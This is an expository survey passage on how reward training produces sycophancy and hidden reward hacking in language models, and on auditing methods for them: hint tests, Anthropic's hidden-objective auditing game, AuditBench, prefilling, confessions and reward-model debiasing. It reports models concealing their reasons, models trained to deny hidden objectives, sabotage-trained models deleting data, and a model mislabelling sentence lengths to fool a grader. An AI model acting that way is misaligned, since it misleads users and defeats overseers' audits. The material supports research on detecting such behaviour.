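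A model can mislead people without intending to. If persuasive wrong answers score higher than clumsy ones, training makes the persuasive ones more common, whether or not the model represents them as wrong. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled raters far less often, so the problem was mainly what the reward measured.

The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the raters worked under tight time limits. Later experiments on misleading explanations, including those by Ferreira and colleagues, have often used language models as judges, so this study is still the most direct evidence about human raters. Wu and colleagues reviewed more recent experiments in which people preferred and trusted assistants that validated them. Those experiments support the same conclusion but did not compare a model before and after training.

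In the cover letter example, training on approval may therefore favour whichever explanation of the praise users find most convincing, and "Your letter was strong" is likely to be rated highly.

### What models know about their own habits

The chatbot may also be unable to report what caused its praise. Training changed its parameters but left it no readable record of which scores led to which changes. When the user asks about the praise, the chatbot can draw on the conversation, its general knowledge and whatever its network computes while it writes the reply. It can reread its compliment and infer a likely reason, as an outsider would.

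*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on such models, likens the models' explanations to those people gave in experiments described by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977. Participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. They believed what they said, so they weren't lying.

Language models have some knowledge of what training has done to them. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned models on examples of a behaviour, with no description of it. Models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking. A model trained to write insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure", as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts. The cover-letter chatbot might also be able to report that it tends to compliment people.

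In these examples, the models described what they did but not why training had made them do it. A chatbot could know that it praises most letters without knowing that a reward model overvalued praise, so describing its behaviour would still not explain the compliment.

A model may not need to inspect itself to describe its behaviour accurately. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes that this kind of self-knowledge sometimes survives when finetuning changes only a bias vector, which adds the same pattern to the network's activity each time. A pattern that makes risky choices more likely might also make the word "risky" more likely in a self-description. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found such self-knowledge easy to induce but confined to particular domains.

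Researchers disagree about how much special access models have to themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data about that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, the models' judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence mixed.

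In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to estimate how often they would behave in certain ways across nine sets of tests. For sycophancy, the models estimated how often they would abandon a correct answer when the user objected, for each of a range of academic subjects. The researchers then correlated the estimates with measured behaviour, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 meaning no relationship.

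| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, shown the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself gave no more information than asking it about AI systems in general. Larger models did not do detectably better. On the sycophancy test, Llama 3.3 70B predicted from the description alone that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, but its actual rate varied by subject.

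Naming a model in the question consistently made the answers more favourable to it. On tests where a high rate was harmful, estimates based on a description were 15 percentage points lower when the question was about the model itself than when it was about AI agents in general. On tests of misuse under pressure, questions about any named model always produced denials, whereas general questions produced answers that partly tracked real behaviour. These denials may have suppressed general knowledge about AI systems rather than any knowledge the model had of itself.

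Blandfort and Pawar suggest why a model might have access to one fact about itself and not another. The computation that produces a reply can represent a property of that reply, such as whether it will contain a compliment. But how often the model compliments people depends on its behaviour across many conversations, so the computation for any single reply need not represent it.

They asked models to predict rates, not to explain a particular sentence, so their results are only indirect evidence about the cover letter. Lindsey came closer to testing individual internal states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He added the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and checked whether the model could report it. According to Blandfort and Pawar, Lindsey found that this ability grows with general capability. However, *Interventional Training Reduces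 Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) points out that a model can pass many such tests by noticing that something is unusual. A habit that training has made normal would not stand out.

### Written reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the chatbot had considered how to please a grader, this might appear in its written reasoning. But a model can also be influenced by something it never writes down.

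Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not omitting it to save space.

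Chen and colleagues also turned the hints into a reward hack by training models with a flawed reward that favoured the wrong answers the hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints, but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026).

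Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. In 90% of the training questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and choosing that answer earned the reward. One cue was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another looked like a leaked answer key. The remaining questions had no cue, and the correct answer earned the reward.

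To confirm that a cue had influenced the model, the researchers moved it to a different wrong answer and checked whether the model followed. After training, it did so more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged the cue's influence in only 11% of those cases, compared with 8% before training. The share of all answers that were unacknowledged hacks was therefore

(1 − 0.11) × 0.99 ≈ 88%.

The reward depended only on the letter the model chose, so this training did not penalise admissions in the reasoning, and the low rate of admissions barely changed. Even a reward that ignores the reasoning can make admissions more common if writing about the cue helps the model follow it. This happened in models that Turpin and colleagues had first trained to mention cues. The ordinary Llama model could follow such simple cues without writing about them.

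Whether a model discloses a hack may therefore depend on how difficult the hack is. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that models often reveal a hack in their reasoning when the hack takes many steps to work out, but often don't when it is simple. Ending an answer with a compliment takes no planning. The chatbot's reasoning could cover the layout of the letter and the user's work history without mentioning praise, and still accurately record everything the chatbot worked out in writing.

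Some omissions are more misleading than the cover-letter chatbot's, whose reasoning would only be incomplete. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies a coding task in which a model can pass the visible tests with a table of stored answers while describing real debugging in its reasoning, which gives a false account of how the program works.

### Newer models and their final answers

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, several of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used was only weakly related to how often it acknowledged the hint.

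These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but they don't show that newer models are more candid. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, acknowledged the hints 39% of the time in their study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The rate of acknowledgement also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as unauthorised access to an answer key, but only 53.9% of those presented as a professor's opinion and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Models most often failed to mention the social influences, which is a poor sign for detecting sycophancy. But this result depends on the classifier used to judge acknowledgement. A different classifier, which first searched for key phrases, put the figure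 for the professor's opinion at 97.3%, because it counted any mention of the professor, even if the model didn't say that the opinion had decided its answer.

Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answers separately. On average, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. The models had just written about the hint, so lack of access cannot explain these omissions.

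Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompts asked the models to select one answer, and a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Such an omission is a failure to mention the hint, and it would become concealment if the model gave a different reason for its choice while still representing the hint as the real one. The cover-letter chatbot would be concealing its reason if it reasoned that compliments score well and then told the user that the letter was strong.

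### Telling the causes apart

Researchers would first need to show that the chatbot's explanation is false. They could give it weaker and weaker letters and see whether the praise continued. If it did, the quality of the letter could not be the reason. They would then need to find out why the chatbot gave that explanation.

| Cause of the silence | Does it imply deception? | Evidence that would support it |
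|---|---|---|
| Nothing rewards an explanation | No | The chatbot reports the real cause when asked, and its report changes if the cause changes |
| Admissions score badly | Only if the chatbot still represents the real cause | The reward model marks down an admission in otherwise similar replies, and admissions become rarer during training while the praise continues |
| The model has no access to the cause | No | Changing the cause inside the network changes the praise but not the explanation, even when the chatbot has every incentive to be accurate |
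| Written reasoning omits the cause | Not by itself | The praise continues for weak letters, but the reasoning never discusses it |

Several rows could apply to the same reply. Training might have removed a chatbot's habit of admitting things, and the chatbot might also have no access to the cause of its behaviour, in which case its denial would be false but not a lie.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calls a model's report grounded if it depends on the internal state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. An accurate report can still be ungrounded. For example, a chatbot that has read about reward models might correctly say that one caused it to compliment users, but give the same explanation if the compliments had come from its supervised finetuning data.

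A model that gives an ungrounded report may still be hiding the cause, since it could then also give the same explanation whatever the cause was. To tell whether a model is hiding a cause or doesn't know it, researchers could start with a cause they know the model can read. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts a reason directly into the model's written reasoning, for example that it should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. If the model follows this advice and can still read it, but gives another reason for leaving Einstein out, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

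When a cause isn't written down, researchers could change the incentives instead. They might train one copy of the chatbot to believe that graders reward candour about its motives and another to believe that graders penalise it, as in the o3 experiments. If only the first copy attributed its praise to training, this would suggest the chatbot had known the cause and withheld it. Blandfort and Pawar changed the incentives in some of their tests and found no general sign of hidden self-knowledge, but they say they cannot fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

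The test would need another control because a model that expects a reward for confessing may confess to anything. Researchers could train a similar chatbot that praises only strong letters and give it the same beliefs about candour. If this second chatbot also blamed a reward model for its compliments, the first chatbot's confession would show only that it had learned to say what graders reward.

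## How undisclosed behaviour is found

An auditor's options for finding a behaviour that a chatbot conceals depend on the auditor's access. Members of the public can question the chatbot and read its answers. Its developer can also search the training data, check what the graders reward, examine the network's internal activity and train the model to report on itself.

### Reading outputs

The simplest audit starts with a sample of answers and ends with a list of oddities. Suppose a chatbot has a habit that appears in 1 of every 500 answers. The probability that 1,000 randomly chosen answers contain no example of it is

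(1 − 1/500)^1000 ≈ 13.5%.

Reading 1,500 answers lowers the chance of finding no examples to 5%, and reading 2,300 lowers it to 1%. These figures assume that the reader recognises every example. A reader who notices only one in four would find none in 1,000 answers about 61% of the time.

Detecting a change in how often the habit appears requires reading far more answers. If an update doubles the rate from 1 in 500 answers to 1 in 250, samples of 1,000 from the old and new versions would contain two and four examples on average, a difference that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level, a reviewer would need about 12,000 answers from each version.

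The habit is easier to find if the auditor knows where to look. If it occurs only in answers about cooking, which make up 2% of the total, it appears in one cooking answer in ten. A sample of 50 cooking answers would miss it only 0.5% of the time, but the auditor would first have to think of checking cooking. Anthropic built this difficulty into a test of its own audits by training three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company. These versions deleted data and made harmful changes to code when Anthropic's staff used them for internal work, but generally not in other use.

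Finding examples of a behaviour doesn't reveal its cause. Two mentions of goblins in 1,000 answers could come from the system prompt, fantasy novels in the pretraining data, finetuning examples or a reward signal. OpenAI had to compare reward scores to trace ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to the Nerdy personality's training.

### Questioning the model

An auditor can also ask a model about its behaviour, but the reply may be a denial or a guess. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind game in which Anthropic tested how much questioning and other methods could reveal. The model was the version of Haiku that Sheshadri and colleagues later imitated with Llama. It had been trained on invented documents about 52 reward-model errors and had learned to exploit those errors.

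Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had to explain why it ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of the 52.

One team of researchers from outside Anthropic could only send the model prompts and read its answers. After more than 70 researcher-hours, it had found less than 15% of the behaviours and had not worked out the cause. It sometimes came close. For example, when the team asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each odd behaviour directly.

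Another team showed that the outside team could have succeeded with the right question. It used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. The team began the reply with "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", which imitated a private note. It generated hundreds of continuations and found references to reward models and an Oxford study among them. When the team asked directly about that study, the model described all 52 errors. Marks and colleagues warn that prefilling may stop working on models that are better at keeping secrets.

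### Searching the training data and the scores

All three teams that had the training data succeeded. They received a pretraining corpus of 4.5 million text sequences. About 1 in 10,000 was one of the invented documents, which made them too rare to find by reading at random. The team that used prefilling now had words to search for, and it solved the game in six hours, partly by luck. It had searched for two fictional people mentioned in a training example, and one of the names, Carlos Mendoza, also appeared in an invented document about somebody else, because the language model that wrote the documents tended to use that name. The team was about to search for "reward model", which would have found the documents immediately.

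After the game, the researchers tested searches more systematically. Keyword searches based on the model's odd behaviours mostly failed, though searching for "Python" and "CamelCase" together worked. Semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, did better. Searching with a description of the behaviour, such as "recommending popular movies", often found the right documents, but searching with an example of it usually didn't.

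These searches depended on documents that described the hidden objective. When the researchers skipped the document stage in another training run, the model exploited reward-model errors much less, so the documents that revealed the objective had also helped to create it. An ordinary reward-model error comes from a slight bias across thousands of comparisons, so there is no such document to find.

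For ordinary errors, the grader's scores are a better place to look. A developer can rescore pairs of answers that differ in one feature, or use an automated search like the one that found Skywork-V2-8B's preference for triple spaces. Either method produces a list of features that the grader overvalues. The policy's habits won't match that list exactly, so a developer needs both the scores and the outputs to connect a habit to its source.

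### Examining internal activity

Auditors can use a sparse autoencoder to list the internal features that a text activates, then interpret each feature by reading the training passages that activate it most. In Anthropic's game, one researcher entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." One of the features this activated was also active on the invented documents, which revealed the answer after 90 minutes of work. Most of the researcher's teammates were in California and still asleep, so the organisers split the team and let the others continue without the solution.

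The others needed 11 hours. They started with a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and then looked at similar features. One of those led them to 44 finetuning examples, out of about 70,000, in which the researchers had accidentally left the model's hidden planning. The team prefilled responses with the planning format, collected more odd behaviours, and put them in a single prompt. The feature for reward-model errors was the eighth most active on that prompt.

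The autoencoder was partly a convenient way of searching the data. Marks and colleagues found that a semantic search could have reproduced the fastest solution, although it failed on some prompts where the autoencoder succeeded. Four teams of different sizes are not enough to establish which method is best. Features are also harder to interpret when no document describes what the model has learned. An active feature may accompany a behaviour without causing it, as with the shared feature in the Llama replication.

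### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can't play such a game again once they know the answer. In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues released their Llama replication as a test case for new methods, but it is only one model with one objective. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore built 56 models and replaced the human auditors with a language model.

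Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviours, including flattering users, deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations and favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive replies or by using KTO, a stricter method that also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

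The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and use one additional tool, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and prefilling, text completion or writing the user's side | 34.5–35.0% |
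| Chat and text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's side, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three questioning methods did not help the agent when it had to operate them itself. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and when it used prefilling, it often started the reply with words that the model under investigation would probably have written anyway. The methods became the best tools when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results.

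A tool can produce good evidence in a separate test without helping the agent that uses it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call a tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent failed to interpret the evidence. In models that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Summaries of test conversations with another model described that model's steadily rising enthusiasm, which the agent mistook for sycophancy.

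Other tools sent the agent in the wrong direction. Steering adds a pattern to a model's internal activity, here to try to make the model more honest. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Agents that read the summaries of test conversations questioned the model only about a third as often as agents that had only ordinary chat.

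Among models trained on documents and taught to be evasive by imitation, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with an internal tool. But on models trained with KTO, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points on average.

The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected detection at least as much as the choice of tool. Text completion with prompts from a second model exposed 87% of the behaviours planted through documents when they were hidden by imitation, and 83% when they were hidden with KTO. This is unsurprising, since a model trained on documents about its own behaviour is likely to reproduce parts of them when asked to continue a text. For models trained on example conversations and KTO, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A habit learned from a reward model isn't learned from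 such documents either, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how hard it would be to find.

The results for sycophancy depended on its form. The agent reliably identified flattery through ordinary chat because the model flattered users in most conversations. With chat alone, it identified deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs, compared with 41 when it had the test conversations, which had up to 15 turns. The test conversations made detection worse for a model that withheld information to protect animals. The agent found this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, but in only 37 when it also had the test conversations.

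These success rates come from a test that was lenient in some respects. The agent knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it had ten guesses. Because the benchmark included no normal models, it can't show how often the agent would wrongly report a planted behaviour in one. A guess counted as correct if it named the behaviour, whereas the teams in Anthropic's game had to find the cause.

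### Training models to acknowledge reward hacks

If a model's explanations are unreliable, developers can try to train it to give better ones. Turpin and colleagues did this with their small Llama model before the reinforcement learning that taught it to follow cues to wrong answers. They collected cases where a cue had changed the model's answer but the model had not mentioned it. Claude Sonnet 4 then edited the model's reasoning as little as possible so that it named the cue as the reason for the answer, and the researchers finetuned the model on the edited reasoning.

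This finetuning used two kinds of cue, including text implying that the model had already suggested an answer. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded wrong answers for all seven kinds. The table shows results for the five kinds that the finetuning left out. It also includes a third model, which the researchers instead trained to ignore cues.

| Finetuning before reinforcement learning | Hacks acknowledged before | Hacks acknowledged after | Unacknowledged hacks after, as a share of all answers |
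|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Acknowledge cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models followed the cues more than 99% of the time by the end, so the method made hacking visible without reducing it. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to ignore cues had unacknowledged hacks in only 2.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for the model trained to acknowledge them. Reinforcement learning on the flawed reward then led the model trained to ignore cues to follow them again, almost always without mentioning them. Removing a behaviour before training on a reward that favours it may therefore only make the behaviour harder to see.

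Training the model to acknowledge cues lowered its accuracy only slightly. On questions without cues, it scored 63% after reinforcement learning, compared with 65% for the model that had no finetuning. But to build the training examples, the researchers had to know some cues already and be able to move them to prove that they affected the model's answers. If a reward model's preferences were unknown, a developer would first have to find a few by other means.

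### Training models to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on a much simpler kind of admission. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each in two short conversations, for a total of 770. The assistant answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly.

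Researchers tested the model on four long tasks in which it served a user while secretly pursuing another aim. In one task, it organised a day trip and arranged to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. The system prompt specified the secret aim and told the model to keep it confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective and compared its replies with those from runs without one.

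Before finetuning, the model always denied having a hidden objective. After finetuning, it almost always admitted having one when it did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the runs without one. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of confessions that are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. A fixed series of four questions also drew out 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before finetuning. On three of the four tasks, these results held even when the system prompt supplied an innocent cover story.

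Li and colleagues got the best results when they started with a multiple-choice question and then moved to open ones. Starting with an open question led to more denials. Questions about whether the model had caused harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives. The finetuning did not make the model less likely to carry out its secret task.

The experiment solves only part of the problem. The secret aim was in the model's prompt, so the model could read it while answering, and it reported having the instruction whether or not it had managed to carry it out. A chatbot that praises mediocre cover letters because of its training has no instruction in its prompt to read. This kind of finetuning could help if the chatbot represents the cause of its behaviour but denies it, but not if it has no representation of the cause.

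The deliberate mistakes in the training data also seem to have been essential. The original model already answered the follow-up questions honestly, and training it only on those honest replies reportedly had almost no effect. In a related experiment, other researchers trained models on honest self-reports, which raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five new settings. In three of those settings, the researchers had trained models to lie.

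### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a separate report after its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the report's honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

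In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model wrote that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)", although some of the labels were wrong, which could have fooled a grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. Because this is a share of all cases, the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth. OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

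### A reward for honesty is also a proxy

A reward model that scores confessions can make errors like any other. If it favours long confessions, or admissions of trivial faults, the language model will learn to produce them. The same problem arises when developers reward good reasoning. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reward hacking persists even when a grader scores each reasoning step, because models learn to write steps that disguise it.

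OpenAI's researchers argue that confessions are less vulnerable. Willison (2026) quotes four of them comparing the method to an anonymous tip line where a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep what it gained by misbehaving. They also expect a true account backed by evidence to be easier to produce than a false one that convinces the judge.

An experiment supports using confessions to find undisclosed behaviour. The researchers used a weak language model to judge both a policy's answers and its confessions. The policy learned to fool the judge with its answers, which became less accurate even as their scores rose. But its confessions became more honest, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure. The researchers didn't repeat the run without the confession reward, so the confessions might have improved anyway as the policy's way of fooling the judge became more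 regular and easier to recognise.

The tip-line argument addresses only one reason for silence, which is that admissions score badly. It doesn't help a model report causes it can't represent. The other argument depends on what the judge can check. A judge can check how many words are in a sentence, but not why a chatbot praised a cover letter. An easily invented explanation, such as "I was trying to be encouraging", might score as well as the true one. The praise also may not break any instruction, in which case the report wouldn't need to mention it.

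The confession training also showed signs of ordinary proxy problems. The judge tended to give longer confessions higher scores, and false confessions became slightly more common on some tests. The researchers found no deliberate omissions in the model's confessions even before the training, so its later improvement may reflect greater thoroughness more than greater honesty. In experiments at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to lie, except in a specially marked section where they trained it only to be honest. The same lies still appeared in that section.

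The objection applies less directly to the other two methods, because Turpin et al. and Li et al. taught candour by example and so gave the models no honesty score to exploit. In Turpin's experiment, acknowledgements became more common even though the reinforcement learning rewarded only the final answer. Imitation can still teach a model to sound candid without being candid, so the low rate of false confessions in Li's experiment is important.

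### Deployed models and planted flaws

Researchers have traced a habit in a deployed chatbot to its apparent source only with the simplest methods, such as reading answers, counting words and comparing reward scores. Inspecting internal activity has linked some of Claude's habits of style to grader awareness, which is a more limited result. The grader gap revealed growing reward-seeking in o3, but not in the released version.

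The successful searches for a hidden objective were in models where researchers had planted one, and the auditors of Anthropic's Haiku knew there was something to find. Turpin's and Li's teams also tested their methods on flaws they had planted themselves. OpenAI tested confessions on a commercial-scale model, but in stress tests, not in deployment.

An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden objective, so the value of a clean result depends on how often the audit detects hidden objectives when they exist. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 58% of hidden objectives (the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench), a clean result lowers the probability that the model has one from 5% to 2.2%. If it detects 22%, as with the hardest models, the probability falls to 3.9%.

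## Correcting the reward, and what correction misses

When developers find that a reward signal favours something they don't want, they can stop using it, as OpenAI did with the signal behind ChatGPT's goblins. Dropping the signal is rarely practical with a general reward model, because the score that overvalues flattery or bold type also reflects everything the reward model has learned about good answers. Developers therefore try to change one part of the score and keep the rest.

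### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest correction takes points off for the unwanted feature. For length, it is

corrected score = r(x,y) − λ · length of y,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A large λ also punishes answers that need to be long. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character. With it, a reward model called FsfairX picked the better of two answers more often when that answer was the shorter one (85.1% of the time, up from 77.9%) and slightly less often when it was the longer one (93.5%, down from 95.1%).

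The side effects were larger when another reward model, GRM, labeled the training data for Llama 3 8B. The penalty made the trained model's answers 28% shorter. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.5% to 44.5% when the benchmark adjusted for length, but fell from 47.5% to 40.2% without the adjustment. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so the fall could reflect its bias toward long answers or a real loss of useful content.

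For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive how large the penalty should be. They require that training make agreement with a user's false belief no more common than it was in the starting model. Among the policies that meet this condition, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. It turns out to be the optimal policy for the reward r − λA, where A is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it does not, and

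λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀)).

m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its corrections. The penalty divides m₁ by exp(λ/β), which makes it equal to m₀, so training no longer changes how often the model agrees. If m₁ is below m₀, no penalty is needed.

The right penalty depends on how strongly the developer optimises. In the earlier example, every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 3. The formula gives a penalty of 0.83 points at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25 it gives no penalty, because optimisation already favours the few corrections that score 3.

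This correction stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove any that the starting model already had. It also requires a different penalty for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation, so the researchers derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. They tested neither version. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection.

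Any such penalty needs a detector that recognises both false beliefs and agreement with them. The detector is another grader, and a policy can exploit its mistakes. For instance, an answer might support a false belief by presenting only the facts that favour it, without endorsing it.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

A length penalty is easy to write because a program can count words. Hedging is harder to count, so Fein and colleagues remove features like this from the reward model's internal activity. They start with pairs of answers that differ only in the feature, such as a plain answer and the same answer with a hedge. For each answer, they record h, the list of numbers in the network's final internal state from which its last layer computes the score. They subtract the average h of the plain answers from the average h of the hedged ones and scale the result to length 1.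 This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. To score a new answer, they replace h with

h′ = h − α(p·h)p.

The product p·h measures how strongly the answer's internal state points in the hedging direction, and α sets the fraction of that component to remove, so α = 1 removes all of it. To correct several errors at once, the method first adjusts the directions so that each is at right angles to the others.

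If the last layer computes a weighted sum, w·h, the correction changes the score by −α(p·h)(w·p). For example, suppose w·p is −0.4, and p·h is 3 for a hedged answer and 1 for a plain one. The hedging direction then takes 1.2 points off the hedged answer and 0.4 off the plain one. Removing the direction restores both amounts, which eliminates the hedged answer's 0.8-point disadvantage. However, if the same direction also carries useful information, the correction removes that too.

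Correcting for length greatly reduced the older DeBERTa model's preference for padding and the newer models' excessive dislike of it. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark, the correlation between length and DeBERTa's scores fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The five reward models' average accuracy on the benchmark fell by 0.8 points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers' statistical test allowed for a loss of up to 5 points, roughly the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

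The length correction also helped when reward models chose among 64 answers to each prompt. The selected answers' length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five reward models, and average accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The correction for hedging reduced the penalty on expressions of doubt in all five reward models. The corrected models still preferred plain answers when they ranked a question's answers correctly, but preferred hedged answers when they ranked them incorrectly, so hedging became more closely tied to real uncertainty. The correction for position significantly reduced the variation between positions in three models.

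A related experiment on stated confidence (low, medium or high) showed that removing too much can do harm. For the Qwen-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between the confidence it preferred and its correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For the Llama-based Skywork model, α = 1 already lowered the correlation, from 0.35 to 0.13.

Fein and colleagues could not correct sycophancy with this method. Reducing agreement with users' wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems. A user's suggestion is often right, so a reward model may use the same internal signal to recognise agreement and to judge correctness. The researchers also class the preference for particular models' styles as hard to correct this way, because style is mixed up with content and its effect on the score can depend on the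 prompt.

Shinoda and colleagues instead edit individual neurons. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with any of five features (length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt) and fix those neurons at their median values. When the corrected GRM labelled the training data, Llama's win rate rose to 41.9% with the length adjustment and 50.1% without it. But the correction avoided side effects in FsfairX largely because it changed that model very little. FsfairX's accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%.

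### Constraining rubric weights

A rubric with separate weights allows a more direct correction. Gaebler and colleagues had found a positive weight on sycophancy in the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings, so they replaced it with a penalty, and tried the same penalty on Qwen and GPT-OSS. They used the modified reward to pick the best of several existing answers to each prompt, then finetuned the models on those answers. They measured sycophancy by asking each model to rate the same text from 1 to 5, both after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it.

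The penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models, even for written arguments, although the training texts were only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the grader's sycophancy scores were imprecise. If the grader mistakenly gives the more sycophantic of two answers a lower sycophancy score, a heavy penalty favours that answer.

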